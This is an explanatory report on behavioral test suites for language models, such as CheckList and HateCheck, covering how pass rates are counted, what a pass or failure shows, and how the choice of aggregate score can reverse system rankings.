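# Behavioral test pass rates as coverage measures and aggregate scores

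## How behavioral test suites work and how pass rates are counted

A behavioral test suite is a collection of tests that check a language system's outputs on chosen inputs without looking inside the system. Each test covers one skill, such as handling negation or coping with typos. The usual result is a pass rate, which is the share of test cases on which the system behaves as the tester expected. Researchers have run such suites on text classifiers, question-answering systems and, more recently, large language models. Pass rates are harder to interpret than exam marks because they can change depending on which skills the suite's writers choose to test, how many cases they write for each skill and how they word them.

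Much of the vocabulary of behavioral testing comes from *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which introduced CheckList, a method and a software tool for testing language systems. CheckList adapts black-box testing from software engineering, in which a tester gives a program inputs and compares the outputs with what the program should do. The paper won the Best Overall Paper award at the 2020 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

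### Why accuracy was not enough

They criticized the held-out test set, the examples from the same source as the training data that developers set aside to measure ordinary accuracy. Because both sets come from the same source, they share its biases, and a shortcut that worked in training will tend to work in the test. A single accuracy figure also doesn't show developers where the errors lie.

Sentiment analysis, the task of labeling a text as positive, negative or neutral, illustrates the problem. Ribeiro and colleagues tested versions of BERT and RoBERTa, two widely used language models of the time, that had been trained further on sentences from movie reviews. The two models reached 92.7% and 94.8% accuracy. About 18% of the validation sentences contained negation, and on those the models' accuracy was still 91.5% and 93.9%. These figures would have given a developer no reason to suspect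 a problem with negation.

The next test used sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", where a negation at the end cancels the negative word. BERT failed on 84.8% of them and RoBERTa on 7.2%, a gap of about 78 points, compared with 2.4 points on ordinary negated sentences. The test sentences are about airlines and the training sentences are about films. That difference might explain some failures, but probably not these, because BERT failed on 0.0% of short, plain airline sentences such as "That cabin crew is extraordinary".

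### A grid of capabilities and test types

In CheckList, the tester fills in a grid whose rows are capabilities, or broad skills, and whose columns are three types of test. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest ten capabilities: vocabulary, taxonomy (synonyms and antonyms), robustness to typos and irrelevant changes, named entities, fairness, the order of events, negation, coreference (working out whom a pronoun refers to), semantic roles (who did what to whom) and logic. They present the list as a starting point and tell testers to add whatever their own task needs. A cell can hold several tests, or none if that type of test makes no sense for the capability.

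A minimum functionality test is a set of simple inputs with known correct labels. For example, a sentiment classifier fails the case "The food is not poor" if it labels the sentence negative instead of positive or neutral.

In an invariance test, the tester changes the input in a way that should not change the output. For example, the tester might take a real tweet to an airline about flying to Cuba, replace "Cuba" with "Canada", and check that the predicted sentiment stays the same.

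A directional test changes the input in a way that should move the output in a stated direction or to a stated label. In the sentiment suite, the test often requires only that the output not move the wrong way. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make the predicted sentiment more positive. Tests with a stated label appear in another task, deciding whether two questions are duplicates. "How many people are there in England?" and "What is the population of England?" are duplicates, but if the tester replaces "England" with "Turkey" in only one of them, the right answer becomes "not duplicates".

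Invariance tests, and directional tests of the "You are lame" kind, don't need labeled data. They can use raw tweets because they compare the system's predictions with each other, but they don't check whether those predictions are correct. A system that calls a furious tweet positive still passes an invariance test if its prediction stays positive when "Cuba" is changed to "Canada".

### From one template to many cases

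Writing thousands of sentences by hand is slow, so CheckList uses templates, which are sentences with slots that software fills from word lists. Ribeiro and colleagues use the template "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}." as their example throughout. The list of negations starts with "didn't" and "can't say I", the positive verbs with "love" and "like", and the things with "food", "flight" and "service". The software makes every combination, so these entries alone give 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 sentences, from "I didn't love the food" to "I can't say I like the service", all of which the model being tested should classify as negative.

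Suppose that an imaginary system copes with every combination except "can't say I love", where the word "love" wins out and the system answers "positive":

| | food | flight | service |
|---|---|---|---|
| I didn't love the … | pass | pass | pass |
| I didn't like the … | pass | pass | pass |
| I can't say I love the … | fail | fail | fail |
| I can't say I like the … | pass | pass | pass |

Nine of the twelve cases pass, so the pass rate is 75% and the failure rate is 25%. If the tester adds "don't" to the negation list, that creates six new sentences. The system gets them all right, so the pass rate rises to 15 out of 18, or 83%, although the system has not changed. If the tester adds four more nouns instead, the suite grows from 12 cases to 28. Each new noun adds three passes and one failure, so the pass rate stays at 75% and the tester learns nothing new about negation from the extra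 cases.

Long lists are useful because they add variety to the test sentences. If a system handles some forms of negation but not others, as the imaginary one does, a handful of sentences can miss the fault. To help testers think of entries, the CheckList software lets them blank out a word and collect suggestions from a language model. For "I really {mask} the flight", it suggests "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret", which the tester sorts into positive and negative lists for later use.

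Multiplying templates by word lists quickly makes suites large and lopsided. In *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023) count about 68,000 minimum functionality cases in the CheckList sentiment suite, all generated from templates, compared with 9,000 directional and 8,000 invariance cases. Those proportions reflect the length of the word lists at least as much as anyone's view of what matters in sentiment analysis.

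### Counting passes

Luz de Araujo and Roth describe a suite as a hierarchy, an idea they take from earlier work by Paul Röttger and colleagues on hate-speech detection. The top level consists of capabilities, such as negation, which they call "functionality classes". Each capability contains functionalities, which are specific behaviors such as "a negated positive statement is negative". Each functionality contains test cases, such as the input "The movie was not good" with the expected output "negative".

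In their notation a test case is a pair (X, b). X is a list of one or more inputs, and b is a rule that takes the system's predictions for those inputs and returns 1 if the system behaved as expected and 0 if it did not. For a functionality with n test cases, the pass rate is the sum of these outcomes divided by the number of cases:

pass rate = (b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ) / n

The failure rate is one minus the pass rate. For a minimum functionality test, X contains a single sentence, and b compares the model's prediction with the label. For an invariance test, X contains the original text and all its altered versions, and b returns 1 only if the model gives every altered version the same label as the original.

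So a tweet that appears with ten different place names is one case, and one slip among the ten fails it. This matters when comparing numbers. If each swap had an independent 2% chance of flipping the label, a test with one swap per tweet would show a 2% failure rate and a test with ten swaps per tweet would show about 18%, for the same system with the same weakness. (Real slips are unlikely to be independent, so the gap would usually be smaller.)

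The formula gives a figure for each functionality, but it doesn't define how to combine those figures into one for negation as a whole or for the whole suite.

### The tester draws the line between pass and fail

Whether a test case passes or fails depends on thresholds. In CheckList's invariance tests, a case fails only if the predicted label changes and the probability moves by more than 0.1. The training data for BERT and RoBERTa had only positive and negative labels, so Ribeiro and colleagues counted a probability of positive sentiment between one third and two thirds as "neutral".

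Suppose a new city name moves BERT's probability of positive sentiment from 0.70 to 0.64. The label changes from positive to neutral, but the case passes because the shift of 0.06 is within the tolerance. A move from 0.70 to 0.55 also changes the label to neutral, but it fails because the shift is 0.15. A move from 0.95 to 0.70 is larger than either, but it passes because the label is still positive. Luz de Araujo and Roth define invariance without a tolerance, so the first case would fail under their definition.

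The neutral band affected the failure rates. On sentences like "The company is Australian", BERT failed 94.6% of the time and RoBERTa 81.8%, while the three commercial services failed between 0.0% and 7.6%. Ribeiro and colleagues explain that the two research models were trained only on binary labels. The 94.6% is therefore not a measure of how badly BERT understands neutral sentences.

Directional tests also have a tolerance. One adds a positive phrase to a tweet and counts a failure only if the sentiment score drops by more than 0.1. Luz de Araujo and Roth noticed that some tests that forbid a rise in confidence were impossible to fail. The BERT model they tested had an average confidence of 0.97 on the suite, and a prediction already at maximum confidence cannot become more confident, so passing those tests provides no information.

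None of these settings is fixed. *CheckList*, the software Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues released with their paper, lets the tester write any rule that returns pass, fail or "does not apply". The pass rate's denominator excludes cases marked "does not apply".

The expected behavior in a test can be open to dispute. In *Test It Before You Trust It*, Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2025) ran CheckList-style tests on GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. The model labeled "I'm really hungry" as neutral and "I'm really starving" as negative. They counted this as a failure, on the grounds that swapping in a synonym should not change the sentiment, but many people would accept the model's labels. The expected behavior can also be plainly wrong. Luz de Araujo and Roth found that one functionality in the CheckList suite for duplicate questions labeled "Is Rachel faithful to Christian?" and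 "Is Christian faithful to Rachel?" as duplicates. A system that correctly told such questions apart would have failed every case, so they corrected the label before running their own experiments.

### Reading the 2020 results

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the commercial sentiment services of Microsoft, Google and Amazon in November 2019, and got similar results in April 2020. The systems are long out of date, and the figures are useful now mainly as an example of what such a table contains. These are some of the failure rates, in percent:

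| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated negative ("The food is not poor.") | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| Negated neutral ("This aircraft is not private.") | 40.4 | 39.6 | 74.2 | 98.4 | 95.4 |
| Negation at the end ("… but it wasn't.") | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| Changed locations | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Swapped letters (typos) | 5.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 5.2 | 3.8 |

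Google's 20.8% failure rate on changed locations means that for about one tweet in five, a different place name changed the label and moved the score by more than 0.1. The test doesn't check whether the original label was right. On the template "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}.", Google's service failed 76.4% of the cases, but its failure rates on the other negation tests in the table ranged from 39.6% to 90.4%. Each rate applies to a particular way of negating a sentence, not to negation in general. The printed rates also may not be typical of the full suite, because Ribeiro and colleagues chose to print tests with high failure rates.

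Later models do better on tests with similar names. Racharak and colleagues took 50 chat messages, altered each one by hand for most capabilities, and used the same formula, passes divided by tests. Without any worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o passed 88% of the negation cases and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash passed 78%. Newer models have since replaced both. The improvement over the 76.4% failure rate of 2020 is probably real, but these figures don't show its size because the two tests pose different problems. The 2020 test used sentences like "I can't say I love the food", while the later one turns "I'm so tired" into "I'm so not energetic".

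Researchers disagree about what pass rates mean. Some see the tests only as a way to find faults, so they take a pass to show little more than the absence of the particular weakness tested. Others combine the pass rates into a score and use it to compare systems. A third group uses the pass rate on a sample of cases to estimate how the system would behave on a wider range of inputs.

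## The view that tests find faults and a pass proves little

The idea that tests can reveal faults but can't certify a system is older than language technology. Its best-known wording comes from the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that programmers can use testing "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence".

His argument began with a circuit in a computer at his university that, according to the documentation, could multiply any two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2⁵⁴ such multiplications, or about 18 quadrillion, and trying them all at some tens of microseconds each would take more than 10,000 years. A tester can therefore try only a sample, which may miss entire classes of awkward multiplications. The circuit will also perform only a tiny fraction of the possible multiplications in its lifetime, but nobody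 knows in advance which ones, so its users need all of them to be right.

Language has the same problem on a larger scale. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10⁴⁰ strings of ten words. Most are gibberish, but the sensible ones still vastly outnumber the cases in any test suite.

Dijkstra's solution was to stop treating the mechanism as a black box and to show that it is correct by reasoning about its structure. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately gave up this option in CheckList, treating the model as a black box so that testers can also examine commercial systems whose inner workings they can't see. Those testers can't conclude from a pass that the model is correct, and they can't reason about its structure to show that it is.

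Taken literally, though, his sentence is too strong. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay on the quotation, gives two exceptions. If a function accepts a finite set of inputs, a programmer can prove it correct by trying every one. Even if there are infinitely many possible inputs, a passed test proves that there is no bug for the input tried. By that standard, if a system always gives the same answer to the same input, a perfect result on the twelve sentences from "I didn't love the food" to "I can't say I like the service" proves that it handles those twelve, so the dispute is about what the result shows for other inputs.

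### When a pass would prove correctness

Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a theory of test data selection*, proved that a properly structured set of tests can demonstrate that a program has no errors. Their theorem is about the criterion, the rule a tester uses to choose test sets. Adrion, Branstad and Cherniavsky (1982), in *Validation, Verification, and Testing of Computer Software*, set out the two main conditions. A criterion is reliable if the program either passes every test set that satisfies it or fails every one. It is valid if, for any error the program might contain, some test set that satisfies the criterion would expose that error.

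The reasoning is short. Suppose that the program has an error. Because the criterion is valid, the program fails at least one of the test sets that satisfy it. Because the criterion is reliable, the program then fails all the others too. So if it passes the one set that the tester actually ran, it has no error. (The full theorem also requires the criterion to be consistent and complete.)

Behavioral suites don't meet these conditions. Two testers could follow the rule "fill the negation template with some negations, verbs and nouns" and get different results on the imaginary system that failed only on "can't say I love". A tester who used only "didn't" and "don't" as negations would see a pass rate of 100%, while one who included "can't say I" would see failures. The rule therefore isn't reliable. It also isn't valid as a rule for testing sentiment analysis in general, because no way of filling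 the template would reveal that a system misreads the hashtag "#IHateYou".

Ordinary software has the same difficulty. Goodenough and Gerhart showed by example that even testing every statement or every path in a program is usually not enough to make a test reliable. Adrion and colleagues add that no algorithm can find criteria that meet all the conditions, a result they credit to William Howden's 1976 work. They call testing theory probably the most discouraging research area in their field.

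### Negative predictive power

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020), in *HATECHECK*, brought this caution into language processing. HateCheck is a suite of 3,728 cases for systems that detect hate speech, and it covers 29 functionalities. They warn that a good result on one of its tests reveals only the absence of a particular weakness, and does not necessarily show a strength that carries over to other inputs. They call this property negative predictive power. (It is unrelated to the medical statistic "negative predictive value", which is the share of people with a negative test result who really don't have the disease.)

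They credit the term to a 2020 paper by Matt Gardner and colleagues on contrast sets, which are test examples that differ slightly from existing ones but have a different right answer. HateCheck applies the same idea. For example, it contrasts the harmless "I love immigrants" with "I hate immigrants", and a system that reacts only to the word "immigrants" will get one of the two wrong.

Röttger and colleagues say that all finite test sets, including held-out ones, have this limitation to some extent. They would consider it a misuse of HateCheck if researchers used its results to overstate what a system can do. They advise using the suite to supplement a held-out test set of real hate speech.

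Ribeiro and colleagues are just as cautious about fairness. They gave the commercial sentiment services sentences such as "I am a black woman", varying the group, and the services always answered "neutral". They conclude only that the services are not unfair enough to fail such simple tests. BERT failed them, always calling the sentence negative when the group was "black", "atheist", "gay" or "lesbian", and positive when it was "Asian" or "straight".

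A tester can easily miss a gender bias. Ribeiro and colleagues tested a larger version of BERT that answers questions about a short text. They gave it sentences like "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who the doctor was. It wrongly picked the man 89.1% of the time. When they swapped the sexes, so that the man was the doctor, the error rate was 3.2%. A tester who wrote only the second kind of sentence would have seen a nearly perfect result and no sign of bias.

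### Passes that contain no information

Sometimes a pass doesn't even show that a weakness is absent. Röttger and colleagues tested two commercial systems, Perspective from Google Jigsaw and SiftNinja from the company Two Hat. Both results are now history, but they illustrate the problem well. These are some of the pass rates, in percent:

| Test | Right label | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|
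| Neutral statements that name a protected group | not hateful | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Negated hate ("No [group] deserves to die.") | not hateful | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Hate that uses negation ("[group] lives do not matter.") | hateful | 96.4 | 2.9 |
| Direct threats | hateful | 100.0 | 4.5 |
| All non-hateful cases | not hateful | 48.2 | 86.6 |
| All hateful cases | hateful | 89.5 | 9.0 |

SiftNinja labeled nearly everything "not hateful", which is the right answer in the second row and the wrong one in the third. So although it scored much higher than Perspective in the second row, it doesn't handle negation far better. Its behavior is close to a degenerate solution, a trivial strategy that passes tests without doing the task. A program that always answered "not hateful" would pass eleven of the 29 functional tests perfectly and get 31.2% of all cases right, compared with SiftNinja's 33.2%.

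Röttger and colleagues could spot this because they had paired harmless cases with hateful ones. A tester who uses only an invariance test would miss this kind of problem, since a system that always gives the same answer passes every case.

The design of a test can also make a pass meaningless, as with the directional tests that BERT was too confident to fail. One of them puts "I used to think" in front of a statement, which should not make the model more confident in its original label. Suppose that the tester allows a tolerance of 0.1, as Ribeiro and colleagues do in other directional tests. The case then fails only if

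new confidence − old confidence > 0.1

Confidence can't exceed 1, so any prediction that starts at 0.9 or higher is certain to pass, whatever the model does with the altered sentence. Luz de Araujo and Roth used no tolerance, which makes the test slightly easier to fail.

Luz de Araujo and Roth also object that these tests treat a model's confidence as a measure of how intense the sentiment is. Confidence also depends on how difficult or ambiguous a sentence is. A model might be quite sure that "The food was somewhat good" is positive and less sure about "The food was good, I guess", but neither confidence score measures how much the writer liked the food. They suggest that testers use intensity tests only for systems that give sentiment as a number or on a fine-grained scale.

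### What a failure leaves open

A failure is better evidence than a pass because, if the expected label is right, the system has made a mistake. But a failure doesn't show how often that mistake would matter in use. For example, BERT and RoBERTa got 91.5% and 93.9% of the negated sentences in SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences, right, yet BERT failed most of the cases in three of the four negation tests that Ribeiro and colleagues printed.

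One reading is that the templates are unrepresentative. In one test, neutral words separate the negation from the word it cancels, as in "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." BERT failed 74.0% of these cases and RoBERTa 30.2%, but hardly anyone writes sentences like that. The test with negated neutral sentences is also poor evidence, because neither model had learned a neutral label. RoBERTa's failure rates on the remaining tests are 2.6%, 7.2% and 30.2%. These rates only weakly support the claim by Ribeiro and colleagues that RoBERTa, like BERT, fails simple negation.

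Ribeiro and colleagues prefer the other reading, that accuracy on the natural sentences is misleading. A film review usually contains several clues to its verdict. In the invented example "This is not a good film but a dull, lifeless mess", a model can ignore the "not" and still get the right answer from "dull" and "lifeless". The templates remove those extra clues, so a model that can't process the negation has no other words to rely on.

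Both readings may be partly right. The SST-2 validation set has 872 sentences. About 157 of them (18%) contain negation, and BERT got about 13 of those wrong. Suppose that ten of the 157 had the form "I thought it would be awful, but it wasn't". BERT could get eight or nine of those ten wrong, in line with its 84.8% failure rate on the template test, and still reach 91.5% across the 157. The results on natural sentences don't rule out the fault, and the template results don't show how many real reviews it would affect. Measuring that would require sorting the natural sentences by type of negation, but Ribeiro and colleagues report one accuracy figure per model for negation "in some form".

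If the suite is only meant to find faults, this uncertainty matters little. Either way, BERT misreads "but it wasn't", and its developers can decide whether to fix that.

A black-box test gives only indirect evidence of why a model fails. The model's training data may have gaps, or its architecture may be unable to learn the pattern being tested. Röttger and colleagues trained two BERT models with the same architecture on different collections of tweets. On neutral statements that name a protected group, one passed 20.6% of the cases and the other 58.7%, which suggests that the training data caused the difference.

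A finer breakdown is more useful than the pass rate. The first of these models passed 39.5% of the cases in which speakers use a reclaimed slur harmlessly. It got all or nearly all of the cases right for two of the five slurs tested and every case wrong for the other three. A developer could respond by adding training examples for those three slurs, although Röttger and colleagues caution that the extra data might introduce new biases.

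### How many faults testers found

If the purpose of a suite is to find faults, it should be judged by how many faults people find with it. Ribeiro and colleagues did this in a user study with 18 participants, eight from industry and ten from academia. Each had two hours, including instructions, to test a BERT model that decides whether two questions are duplicates. Only one had worked with this task's data before.

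They split the participants into three equal groups. One group got no further guidance, another got short descriptions of the CheckList capabilities, and the last got the descriptions and the template software. All of them wrote only minimum functionality tests. The participants then rated the severity of each fault from 1 (not a bug) to 5. The averages per person were:

| | No guidance | Capabilities | Capabilities and templates |
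|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs of severity 3 or higher | 2.2 ± 1.2 | 5.5 ± 1.7 | 6.2 ± 0.9 |

Most of the gain came with the list of capabilities. People who had it found two and a half times as many bugs as people without guidance, although they wrote fewer cases per test. The unguided group mostly tested vocabulary, synonyms and typos. Templates then multiplied the number of cases per test by about 40, which makes a pass rate look more precise, but the number of bugs found rose only from 5.5 to 6.2, well within the spread of the results. Ribeiro and colleagues do think that variety matters, and report that people without templates often missed bugs because their examples were too alike, even when testing the right concept.

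The study was small, with six people per group, and the method's inventors ran it. Participants also rated the severity of the faults they found themselves, though a new rater who had written no tests gave nearly identical ratings overall.

Ribeiro and colleagues also spent about five hours with the team behind Microsoft's commercial sentiment service. This was a harder trial for the method because the team already tested its service on public benchmarks and on its own sets for things like negation and emojis. It had also fixed many rounds of bugs, some reported by customers. The team came up with about 30 tests and had time to implement about 20. Some covered things Ribeiro and colleagues had not thought of, such as hashtags like "#ILoveYou", implicit negation ("I wish it was good"), and sentences like "There was no AC", which are negative only because people expect air conditioning.

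The team found many bugs it had not known about and planned to fix them in the next version. Ribeiro and colleagues don't say how many, and the session had no comparison group, so it is weaker evidence than the user study. It still illustrates how little existing tests can guarantee, because Microsoft had its own negation benchmark, yet its service failed every case when Ribeiro and colleagues put the negation at the end of the sentence.

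### Choosing and releasing systems

The main objection to this view is practical, because people who choose or release systems need to make positive claims about them, and a list of faults doesn't contain any. A platform that needs a hate-speech filter has to pick one, and a developer has to decide whether a new version is ready for release. Programmers who rely on testing sometimes illustrate the objection with two word processors, one that has been tested extensively and had all the errors found removed, and one that has never been tested. Almost everyone would choose the first, so a history of testing must provide some evidence of quality. Adrion and colleagues also accept this, and conclude that a combination of techniques can increase confidence in software even though testing can't guarantee that it is correct.

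Defenders of the diagnostic view can reply that the first word processor is better because someone found the bugs and removed them, which is the use of testing that Dijkstra allowed. Many release decisions also depend only on failures. On the severity scale in the user study, a 4 means the model may not be fit for production, and a 5 means no model with the bug should be in production. A developer can hold back a version with such a bug without claiming anything about its strengths.

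A buyer can reject systems in the same way. Suppose a platform wants to protect users who quote hateful remarks to condemn them. It has good reason to turn down both Perspective and SiftNinja. Perspective passed only 15.6% of the cases that contain such quotes. SiftNinja passed 79.8% of them, but it caught only 9.0% of the hateful cases in the suite.

Under the diagnostic view, a buyer who needs a positive claim should rely on other evidence, such as accuracy on a held-out test set of real posts. A statistician can also put an upper limit on the failure rate of a system that has passed every case, but only if the cases are a random sample of the inputs that matter, which template cases are not.

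This reply works when the question is whether to reject a system. It is less convincing when every available system has faults and the buyer has to choose one anyway. Röttger and colleagues trained two BERT models. One got 75.5% of the hateful cases and 36.0% of the harmless ones right, and the other got 65.5% and 48.5%. A list of their faults doesn't settle which is better. Someone has to decide how many wrongly deleted posts are as bad as one missed threat, and if the tester won't specify a number, the buyer has to rely on intuition.

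## The view that pass rates can be combined into a score

People who combine pass rates into a single aggregate score want to help a buyer who has to choose between two faulty systems. They rank the systems by this score. The formula has to set how much one kind of failure counts relative to another, so the buyer no longer depends on intuition alone.

Researchers need a single score when they compare many models. Luz de Araujo and Roth trained BERT in 24 ways for each of three tasks and tested every version on a whole suite. When one version does better than another on some functionalities and worse on others, the individual pass rates don't determine how the two rank overall.

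A single score also helps developers when they release new versions, because it makes a general decline easy to notice. However, they can compare scores only while the test suite stays the same. Ribeiro and colleagues report that the team behind Microsoft's sentiment service adds new examples to its benchmarks after each round of fixes. If a system averages 90% over 20 functionalities and its developers add tests for another that it always fails, the average drops to 85.7%, although the system has not changed. To avoid a false alarm, the developers would have to report the score on the old set separately.

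Supporters of a score also argue that it makes the weights public. A buyer who picks a system from a table of pass rates gives some rows more weight than others, but nobody else can see how much. When a formula states the weights, other people can dispute them and recompute the score with their own.

### BELUGA: a plain average and a harmonic mean

The most fully worked-out score of this kind is part of BELUGA, a method that Luz de Araujo and Roth built to study what happens when developers train a model on test cases. The score itself can be computed for any model. It starts with the plain mean of the pass rates of all n functionalities:

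a = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

It then combines this mean with b, the model's result on the held-out test set. For sentiment analysis b is accuracy, and for question answering it is the share of answers that match the reference answer exactly. The combined score, G, is the harmonic mean of the two:

G = 2ab / (a + b)

A little algebra shows how G differs from an ordinary average:

G = (a + b)/2 − (a − b)² / (2(a + b))

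The term after the minus sign is zero when a and b are equal, and it grows with the square of the gap between them. Suppose one model has a = 60% and b = 92%, and another has a = 75% and b = 77%. Both have an ordinary average of 76%, but G is 72.6% for the first and 76.0% for the second.

The BERT sentiment model that Luz de Araujo and Roth used as their baseline is close to the first of these. It had an accuracy of 91.7% and a G of 72.9%, which implies an average pass rate of about 60.5%. A question-answering model that they had trained on test cases was a more extreme case. It gave exactly the right answer to only 3.8% of the held-out questions, but the figures imply that it passed about 90% of the suite. Its G was 7.3%, while an ordinary average would have been about 47%. Even a perfect result on the suite would have raised G only to 7.4%, because a harmonic mean is always less than twice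 the lower of its two values.

A single functionality has little weight in G. When a and b are equal, the suite and the held-out test set each have a weight of 50%, and the suite's n functionalities share its half. In a suite with 50 functionalities, each would have a weight of 1%. When a is lower than b, the suite has more weight than the test set. For the baseline sentiment model, one more point on the average pass rate would add about 0.73 points to G, and one more point of accuracy would add about 0.32.

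Luz de Araujo and Roth acknowledge that held-out performance influences G more than any single functionality does. They present this as an advantage of the formula, since it makes the importance of each part explicit.

A more serious weakness is that the harmonic mean penalizes only an imbalance between the suite and the held-out set. Within the suite, BELUGA takes a plain mean, so high pass rates on other functionalities can offset complete failure on one. Suppose a model has 90% held-out accuracy and passes every case in a suite with 50 functionalities. Its G is 94.7%. If it instead fails every case of one functionality, such as direct threats in a hate-speech suite, G drops only to 93.8%.

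A harmonic mean over the functionalities would prevent this, because a single pass rate of zero would reduce the whole score to zero. But a single faulty test could then also reduce the score to zero. In the CheckList suite for duplicate questions, the wrong label on "Is Rachel faithful to Christian?" would have given a score of zero to any model that classified it correctly. Luz de Araujo and Roth instead report every functionality's pass rate alongside the average.

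### Cases, functionalities and capabilities

BELUGA weights every functionality equally, but a tester could instead weight every case or every capability equally. The simplest method, dividing all passes by all cases, gives the most influence to the tests with the longest word lists.

The CheckList sentiment suite has 68,000 minimum functionality cases (80% of the total), 9,000 directional cases and 8,000 invariance cases. A model that failed every invariance case and passed everything else would have an overall pass rate of 90.6%. If the tester averaged the pass rates for the three test types instead, the same model would score 66.7%. When every case counts equally, a gain of one percentage point on the minimum functionality tests would cancel out a loss of 8.5 points on the invariance tests.

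HateCheck is smaller and more even, but the number of cases per functionality still ranges from 30, for harmless words that look like slurs, to 189, for positive statements about protected groups. The labels are also uneven, with 2,563 of the 3,728 cases hateful and 1,165 not.

HateCheck has more hateful cases than harmless ones, which helps a program that ignores its input. A classifier that always answers "hateful" gets all 2,563 hateful cases right, which is 68.8% of the suite. It scores 100% on 18 of the 29 functionalities and 0% on the other 11, so its average by functionality is 62.1%. Its average by capability, found by averaging the functionalities within each of HateCheck's 11 classes and then averaging the classes, is 57.6%. Averaging its accuracy on hateful cases with its accuracy on harmless cases gives 50%, as it would for any program that always gives the same answer.

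The next table compares the pass rates, in percent, of this program and three of the systems that Röttger and colleagues tested. BERT-D and BERT-F are the two BERT models they trained. The figures by case are theirs, except for the always-"hateful" program, and the other averages are new calculations from their published results.

| | By case | By functionality | By capability | By label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
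| Always "hateful" | 68.8 | 62.1 | 57.6 | 50.0 |
| BERT-D | 63.2 | 63.5 | 63.3 | 55.8 |
| BERT-F | 60.2 | 61.4 | 62.1 | 57.0 |
| Perspective | 76.6 | 76.9 | 76.3 | 68.9 |

The program that ignores its input beats both BERT models when scored by case. It falls behind BERT-D but still beats BERT-F when scored by functionality, and it comes last when scored by capability. BERT-D is ahead of BERT-F in the first three columns because it catches more of the hateful cases, which make up most of the suite, but BERT-F is ahead when hateful and harmless cases count equally. Perspective leads in every column, so that result doesn't depend on which of these methods is used.

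None of these averages is neutral. Averaging by functionality removes the effect of long word lists but gives more weight to whatever the suite's writers divided most finely. HateCheck has five functionalities for spelling variations, such as missing letters and added spaces, and only two for negation. Spelling gets 17% of the weight, but would have gotten 4% if the writers had put all the variations into one functionality. Averaging by capability gives spelling one eleventh of the weight, or 9%, but the result then depends on which capabilities the writers chose to list.

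Researchers don't always combine results in the same way. In *Checking HATECHECK*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) repeatedly left one part of HateCheck out of training and tested BERT on that part. They pooled the predictions from all the rounds and calculated one accuracy figure, because they wanted overall accuracy rather than the average accuracy of the parts. Pooling makes little difference for the suite's seven protected groups, which have equal numbers of template cases, but it gives the largest functionality six times the influence of the smallest. A year later, in BELUGA, they gave every functionality equal weight.

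### A ranking that reverses

The choice of average can also change which of two well-known systems looks better. Ribeiro and colleagues published failure rates for a selection of 17 sentiment tests but didn't average them. The averages below were calculated for this report from that selection, so they illustrate the method and don't measure how good the systems were. They are in percent, and lower is better.

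| | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By test (17 tests) | 29.5 | 39.8 | 35.4 | 30.8 | 21.8 |
| By capability (6 capabilities) | 28.9 | 37.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 17.9 |
| By test, without the two "neutral" tests | 30.7 | 42.0 | 34.8 | 22.0 | 12.8 |

Averaged by test, Microsoft's service is slightly better than BERT. Averaged by capability, BERT is better by three points. The failure rates for each capability explain the reversal:

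| | Tests | Microsoft | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 5 | 5.4 | 21.0 |
| Robustness | 2 | 7.6 | 8.3 |
| Named entities | 2 | 4.7 | 7.1 |
| Order of events | 1 | 41.0 | 18.8 |
| Negation | 4 | 64.4 | 67.6 |
| Semantic roles | 3 | 50.4 | 32.6 |

BERT's largest deficit is in vocabulary, which has five of the 17 tests and so gets 29% of the weight when every test counts equally. One of its largest advantages is in understanding the order of events, in sentences like "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it". That capability has only one test, so it gets 6%. When every capability counts equally, each gets 17%, and BERT moves ahead.

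Nearly all of BERT's deficit in vocabulary comes from the test with neutral sentences, which requires a label BERT had never learned. The negation group also has a test that needs a neutral answer. Without these two tests, BERT leads Microsoft's service by almost nine points, even when the results are averaged by test.

Whether to remove them depends on the purpose. A researcher who wants to know how well BERT handles negation has good reason to leave them out. A company that wants to sort customer messages into positive, neutral and negative needs a system that recognizes neutral ones, so BERT's failure matters whatever its cause.

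The ranking also depends on which capabilities are included. The printed table has no row for fairness, although the commercial services passed the simple fairness tests and BERT failed them. If fairness were added as a seventh capability and Microsoft's failure rate on it were zero, BERT would lose its lead by capability if its own fairness failure rate exceeded about 18%.

Supporters of a score can answer that these calculations are possible only because the weights are visible. They can also look for the weight at which a ranking changes. If the other five capabilities share the remaining weight equally, Microsoft's service and BERT tie when vocabulary gets about 30% of the total, and BERT ranks higher when vocabulary gets less. A buyer only needs to decide whether vocabulary deserves more or less than that.

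Some comparisons are more robust. RoBERTa comes first and Google's service last in all three rows of averages. RoBERTa and BERT also both have lower failure rates than Google's service on each of the 15 tests that don't need a neutral answer, so any set of positive weights on those tests would put them ahead of it.

### Strict and lenient counting

Before averaging results, the tester has to decide whether a partly correct one counts as a partial success or a failure. Invariance tests are strict, so a case fails if the model's prediction changes for even one of ten substituted place names. The tester could instead count that case as nine tenths of a pass.

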